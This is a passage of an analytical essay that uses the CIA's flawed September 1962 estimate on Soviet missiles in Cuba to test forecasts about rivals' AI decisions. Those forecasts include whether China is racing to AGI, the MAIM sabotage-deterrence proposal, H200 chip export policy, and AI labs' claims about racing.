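The record of Soviet behavior that the drafters relied on left out East Germany, where the Soviets had briefly based nuclear missiles in 1959. A January 1961 memorandum about a possible deployment there seems never to have reached the president. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy told his advisers that no Soviet satellite in Eastern Europe had nuclear weapons and that Cuba would be the first. In her Hoover Institution essay, Zegart could not determine whether the drafters had disregarded the report or never known about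 it.

Knowing about the East German deployment should have raised the prior somewhat, because it showed that Moscow would put nuclear missiles on an ally's soil and keep quiet about it. But the precedent is only a partial match, since East Germany was close to the Soviet Union and full of Soviet troops, while Cuba was an ocean away and next to the United States.

The choice of reference class probably mattered more. Strategic missiles in Cuba look very unlikely if the class is Soviet arms programmes for distant clients, such as Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, because none of those countries received any. They look much more likely if the class is nuclear powers that could place missiles on an ally's territory within reach of a rival, since the Americans had done so in Italy and Turkey and the Soviets in East Germany. There is no formula for choosing between these classes, but a forecaster who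 gets very different answers from two reasonable ones should be less confident in either answer.

### A worked example

The estimate gave no odds, so the numbers here only illustrate how the prior combines with the evidence from the anti-aircraft sites. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a probability, the forecaster converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

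Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that strategic missiles are coming, or odds of 1 to 19. If air-defence sites are equally likely with or without missiles, finding them leaves the chance at 5%. McCone thought such costly defences made more sense if they were there to protect something. If the sites are three times as likely when missiles are coming, the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Starting from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same evidence gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

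| Prior | Sites equally likely either way | Sites three times likelier with missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |

In this example, raising the prior from 5% to 20% makes more difference than accepting McCone's argument does. His ratio is also open to dispute. The earlier deliveries to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia lower it towards 1, but the speed and scale of the Cuban programme raise it.

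A ratio of 1 also means the sites were not evidence against strategic missiles. The estimate said that Soviet aid so far appeared "clearly designed to strengthen the defense of the island". This was true, but a missile base would need defending too. People often count evidence as support for a theory when it fits the alternatives equally well. Heuer describes an experiment in which the psychologist P. C. Wason gave 29 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it. They could test their guesses by proposing other sequences, but most proposed only sequences that fitted their first guess, such as ascending even numbers. The rule was any three ascending numbers, and six people got it right at the first attempt.

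In a 1999 study of the Cuba estimate, Gil Merom blamed its failure on this kind of faulty method. He criticised how the agencies compared Cuba with other cases, used evidence to confirm a theory, framed their questions and reviewed their assumptions. His account covers the missing precedent and the misread air defences, which mirror imaging does not explain.

A 14% chance would still have made "unlikely" the right word, but it could also have justified more reconnaissance. Suppose a flight over western Cuba in late September had an even chance of photographing any missiles there and a 2% chance of losing the aircraft. At 14%, the flight would have had a 7% chance of finding missiles, so it would have been worth making unless losing a U-2 was more than three and a half times as bad as finding the missiles late. Even at 5%, it would have been worth making if the two outcomes were equally bad.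 Officials had good reason to fear another U-2 incident, but discovering the missiles only once they were ready to fire would probably have been far worse. A clear photograph that showed no missiles would also have helped, by roughly halving the 14%.

### Noise and deception

Roberta Wohlstetter argued that intelligence surprises happen because it is hard to separate signals, the clues to an adversary's next move, from noise, the much larger number of false or irrelevant reports. She wrote that the signals look obvious afterwards, as they do to a detective-story reader "who turns to the last page first". Her account explains why analysts distrusted refugees who said they had seen missiles, but it explains less about the estimate itself, because its drafters had few signals to work with.

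Soviet secrecy is one reason they had so few. In September Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy and two other senior Americans that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons, and he was convincing partly because Moscow had not told him about the missiles. Shipments of other arms also helped hide the deployment. When President Kennedy imposed the blockade, only seven of the 16 Soviet ships carrying military supplies to Cuba had anything to do with the missiles.

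The Soviets also hid their troops well. Garthoff lists American estimates of about 4,500 men on 3 October, 8,000 to 10,000 by 22 October and 12,000 to 16,000 by 19 November, so even intense surveillance during the crisis missed most of the force. But deception cannot explain why American analysts thought Khrushchev too cautious for such a gamble, because they drew that conclusion from earlier Soviet behaviour.

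### Organisations and culture

Zegart thinks research on the case has paid too much attention to individual psychology. She argues that the estimating process favoured consistency. Repeating the last estimate needed little justification, but an agency that wanted to change it had to explain what was different and persuade every other agency to abandon wording it had already approved. Politics also discouraged change, because congressional elections were weeks away and a more alarming paper would have contradicted the president's assurances that the build-up was defensive.

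Zegart also asks why McCone's dissent never appeared in an estimate. Agencies normally used footnotes to disagree about evidence, but McCone had "a hypothesis in search of evidence". She calls this problem structural secrecy, in which standard formats and procedures filter out ideas that do not fit. The scholar James Wirtz sees McCone's restraint as a virtue, because analysts would have seen pressure from the director as an attempt to politicise their work.

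Zegart's account explains the absence of a warning better than it explains the judgement. Procedure may well have kept McCone's idea out of the paper, but he raised it with Kennedy and his advisers in person. And the experts outside the government who agreed with the estimators had no earlier estimate to defend.

Those outside experts are also a problem for Milo Jones's doctoral thesis, *Constructing Cassandra* (2009), which he and Philippe Silberzahn later developed into a book. Jones blames four lasting features of CIA culture: staff from similar backgrounds, a narrow and would-be scientific idea of reason, a preference for secrets over open information, and a drive for consensus. McCone fits the argument quite well, because he was a businessman with no professional background in intelligence. But the State Department and the armed services also endorsed the estimate, which CIA culture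 cannot easily explain. Jones studies four surprises, including the Iranian revolution and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without a similar study of successful forecasts, it is hard to know whether the CIA had the same culture when it was right.

Heuer reports a related finding by Abraham Ben-Zvi, who examined five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever specific warning signs conflicted with a broad assumption about the enemy, officials trusted the assumption. This finding has the same limitation, since a study of only failures cannot show how often trusting the assumption would have been correct.

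### What would settle it?

The drafts of the estimate would probably be the most useful evidence. If pressure for consistency or consensus caused the error, the early drafts and the agencies' contributions should show more concern than the final text. Lehman's finding that no major disagreement arose counts against this, although analysts can drop a doubt before they write it down. Allied estimates from the same weeks would test mirror imaging, because British or French analysts who made the same mistake probably wouldn't have made it by thinking like Americans. The drafters' files might also show whether they read the East German report and dismissed it, which would mean they misjudged the evidence, or never received it, which would make the wrong prior a failure of organisation.

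The post-crisis inquiries need careful reading because their findings had political consequences. Max Holland points out in *The Politics of Postmortems* that a mistaken estimate would normally embarrass only the intelligence agencies, while the gap in photographic coverage of Cuba could embarrass the White House. The administration therefore had a reason to prefer to blame the analysts' reasoning.

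## What does the case warn of when people predict rivals' AI decisions?

Few writers have applied the September 1962 estimate to AI, and most who have are interested in AI as a forecasting tool. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not rid governments of intelligence surprises. He writes that CIA analysts ruled out missiles in Cuba because they lacked photographs and because the Soviets had never done anything like that. He thinks a system "trained only on historical data" would tend to make the same error.

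The example doesn't quite support Brenner. The drafters' record left out the Soviet missiles in East Germany, so a machine able to search every file might have done better. Brenner also gives no evidence that AI forecasters rely on precedent more than people do. He is more persuasive when he cites Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier a move looks, the less an opponent expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Brenner applies the paradox to Pearl Harbor, but it also fits Cuba, where the danger of deploying missiles was the drafters' main reason for doubting that the Soviets would do it.

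In *Beacon and Warning* (2018), Scoblic similarly compared the excitement about AI prediction with the postwar faith in social science that Kent had shared. He also thought people and machines together might forecast better than either alone, and urged researchers to test this.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin, 2026) lists both Cuba and DeepSeek as strategic surprises. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model shocked American markets and officials in January 2025. The paper puts Cuba under new capabilities and DeepSeek under unexpected behaviour, which seems backwards. By its own account, Cuba was a surprise because the Soviet Union "dared to send the weapons". But DeepSeek overturned an assumption about capability, that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale.

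Langan Riekhof and Lin also name China as the perpetrator of the DeepSeek surprise. But Alvin Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand. If so, even an analyst who understood Beijing's intentions perfectly would not have predicted R1 from them.

None of these writers uses the estimate to judge forecasts of what a rival will do with AI, so any such lesson is an inference from the history.

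### Is China racing to AGI?

Many people in Washington believe that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

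In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that nobody had seen signs of a huge state project to build it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Graylin thinks the two countries are heading for "different destinations". If these writers are right, Americans who assume that Beijing shares their goal are mirror imaging.

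Other researchers think China is making a serious effort to build AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is pursuing AGI while also spreading AI through its economy. It says the state backs several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns through robots and other machines. Matthew Johnson goes further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), calling AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party.

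Johnson's local evidence is good. Two national ministries backed a Beijing institute for AGI research in 2020, and the city's 2023 measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". His national evidence depends more on interpretation. He quotes passages from Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech and the government's August 2025 "AI+" plan that discuss AI, models and software agents but don't mention AGI. Johnson treats the speech as a "tacit endorsement". He also traces the AGI goal back to a 2017 plan, but Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, says that the Chinese term used then can safely be read as just general-purpose AI.

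Qian thinks the meaning had changed by March 2026, when China's new Five-Year Plan called for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI and listed general-purpose models separately. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. Many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results, while the big American labs hope to automate AI research.

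Yet some Chinese labs are doing work that Americans would recognise. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the American phrase "recursive self-improvement", so an analyst who searched only for it would have missed both.

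A forecaster can therefore go wrong in opposite ways, by assuming that rivals want what we want or by assuming that they will go on as before. A 2005 CIA training-school paper, which Smith summarises, lists mirror imaging and status-quo thinking as separate errors. Status-quo thinking comes closer to what happened in 1962, when the drafters expected Soviet caution to continue. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were careful to write that China was not "presently" racing, but a reader who took this as lasting would have been surprised six months later.

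Correcting for mirror imaging can produce the opposite error. Someone who learns not to project Silicon Valley's goals onto Beijing may conclude that Beijing will never adopt any of them. Mirror imaging can also make a rival look less threatening. American Affairs argues that Americans judge the AI race by their own measures, such as scores on difficult tests and the size of data centres, and so overlook China's strength in cheap products that are good enough. It describes Americans as "primed to be surprised once again".

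### Would rivals act against a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) make a much bolder forecast. They predict that if a state seeks dominance through superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, other states will sabotage the project. Those states would feel threatened because their rival might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the expectation of sabotage should discourage any state from trying. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

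MAIM depends on something close to the four conditions that Kent set for predicting a foreign leader:

| Kent's condition | Matching assumption in MAIM |
|---|---|
| The leader is in his right mind | Only "rational actors" have the dangerous AI capabilities |
| He cannot decide alone on a whim | Each state weighs the threat and responds as a unit |
| He knows his country's interests | States see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival |
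| He is well informed | States can watch each other's projects, and each knows that the others are ready to act |

Critics have focused on the last assumption. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns against relying too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss an important new model design. DeepSeek credited R1 partly to better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

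Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the forecast into three steps and gives odds for each, taking the United States as the leader in AI:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

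Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one person's judgements, but readers can see exactly where they disagree, which they could not do with the 1962 estimate. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore recognise the threat too late. He also admits that treating a country as a single decision-maker works less well for the United States than for China, because private companies make many of the key American decisions.

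Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that we should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert" to AI's strategic importance as American ones. They give two reasons: intelligence services spy on rival technology anyway, and many American analysts already understand the stakes. The second reason is evidence only about Americans. The Cuba estimate relied on a similar assumption about how well Moscow understood Washington. Assuming that a rival is alert is prudent when planning a defence against it, but riskier when the plan depends on the rival noticing a threat and being deterred.

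Hendrycks and Khoja have better answers on other points. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections could improve visibility. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences "if it anticipated the robust response".

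Cuba is most relevant to that last condition. Khrushchev went ahead because he thought he could finish before Washington found out. Deterrence through MAIM could fail in the same way, no matter how ready other states were to act.

In their 2026 RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller propose making AI systems and their supporting industries more resilient. A country that could withstand a shock would depend less on predicting its rival correctly.

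### Two forecasts and what happened

In his paper of 1 October 2025, Johnson also forecast that "in the short run" Beijing's strategy would bring more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents.

| Part of the forecast | Johnson's version |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The Party sets the direction, and labs, companies and provinces follow |
| Reference class | Chinese AI policy since 2017, which he reads as moving steadily towards AGI |
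| Stated confidence | "Will" for the new targets and "likely" for later national programmes, with no odds |
| Signs that would change it | None named; one candidate was a new five-year plan that set no targets for AGI |

The plan appeared five months later. It named AGI, but the passage Qian translates sets no deadline or level of capability for it. She adds that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and cites another analyst who thinks the government's 2026 agenda still favours "concrete deployment targets" over general ambitions. Johnson seems to have been right about deployment and about AGI being on the national agenda, but this falls short of the firm targets for model capability he predicted. The plan could also be read as partly supporting the Wire China article. Neither Johnson nor the article had specified beforehand what would count against their position, so the plan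 did little to settle the argument.

American chip policy also implied a forecast that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China and to collect a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The forecast had no odds attached, but the arrangement could raise money only if Chinese companies bought the chips. The natural reference class was their past demand for Nvidia's products.

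The companies did want H200s, but their own government restricted their purchases. In July 2026 Beijing was considering letting them buy 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). That month an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries under case-by-case import licences followed in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Nvidia said it would stop the sales, so later figures cannot show how many chips Beijing would eventually have allowed.

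A forecaster could have judged the companies' demand correctly and still overestimated sales by overlooking Beijing's requirement that companies get approval to buy. Brookings says Beijing limited purchases to protect China's own chip industry. Even when Beijing loosened the limits, it wanted only to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to the analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026).

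The rationing is also modest evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, since a government desperate to build it first would probably have taken more of the chips it was offered. But it doesn't refute Johnson, who thinks Beijing wants AGI built on technology that China controls.

### Companies that expect their rivals to race

AI companies use predictions about rivals to argue against slowing down. The Wire China article describes American companies asking for new energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data to beat China. OpenAI says that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Graylin quotes a common refrain from Silicon Valley labs: "if we slow down, China won't". Anthropic has published two scenarios of competition with China, in which new military uses of AI "will not diffuse slowly". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI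 Competition* challenges that assumption and says people have been placing AGI two years away since at least 2017, though a forecast that was too early then could be correct today.

Nobody has tested the refrain about China directly, because a test would require a substantial American slowdown. The indirect evidence is mixed. Graylin points out that China regulates its AI industry heavily and has slowed its own labs by restricting their chip purchases, so Beijing will evidently accept some delay for the sake of other goals. But he estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. With a gap that small, Chinese labs might well use an American pause to catch up.

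Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies, with China as the excuse. Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. A lab can check its predictions about another company fairly easily by writing down what it expects the competitor to release and by when. It is harder to know whether the race would have happened anyway. Scoblic notes that a hawkish estimate of Soviet policy could lead to tougher American policy, which could push up Soviet military spending. In the same way, a lab that speeds up because it expects its competitors to do so gives them a reason to speed up.

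### When the rival was not racing

Forecasters who conclude from Cuba that they should expect the worst of a secretive rival may overestimate it, as Americans had already done with Germany's atomic bomb effort. Physicists such as Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, partly because a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The American project continued, and in its peak year it cost 0.4% of US GDP.

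In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap". American estimates put the Soviet force at several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union actually had four in 1961, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

The Soviets made a similar mistake about the Americans. They secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The United States had in fact destroyed its stockpile.

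The missile gap is also part of the background to Cuba. In October 1961 an American official told Moscow in a public speech that Washington now knew how few missiles the Soviets had. The following spring Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness. So a rival that turns out to be weaker than feared may still do something unexpected. China's labs are short of chips, and Qian thinks this encourages them to look for routes to AGI that need less computing power. That is a far smaller gamble than Khrushchev's, but it could surprise anyone who judges China's progress by its supply of chips.

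### Where the comparison breaks down

Khrushchev made one decision with a few colleagues and hid it, but much of AI development doesn't come from a single secret decision. Graylin describes China's AI companies as fierce competitors who chose to release their models openly for different reasons. Alibaba, for example, wanted cloud customers, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Nobody in Beijing had to choose open release as a strategy, so analysts had no decision there to predict.

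Forecasters also have far more evidence than the CIA did in 1962. Companies release their models to the public, and Chinese labs often publish technical reports with them, so outsiders can soon check what a model can do. Progress comes in many steps, so forecasters have frequent chances to notice an error. The harder problem is deciding which evidence matters.

Some AI decisions still resemble Khrushchev's. A lab can use a powerful model internally before it tells anyone, and a government can change its import rules without warning. Graylin adds that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it sees critical national interests at stake, and that it has already pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips. If the Chinese government ordered a national project to build AGI, a small group would probably make the decision, and they would have good reason to hide it.
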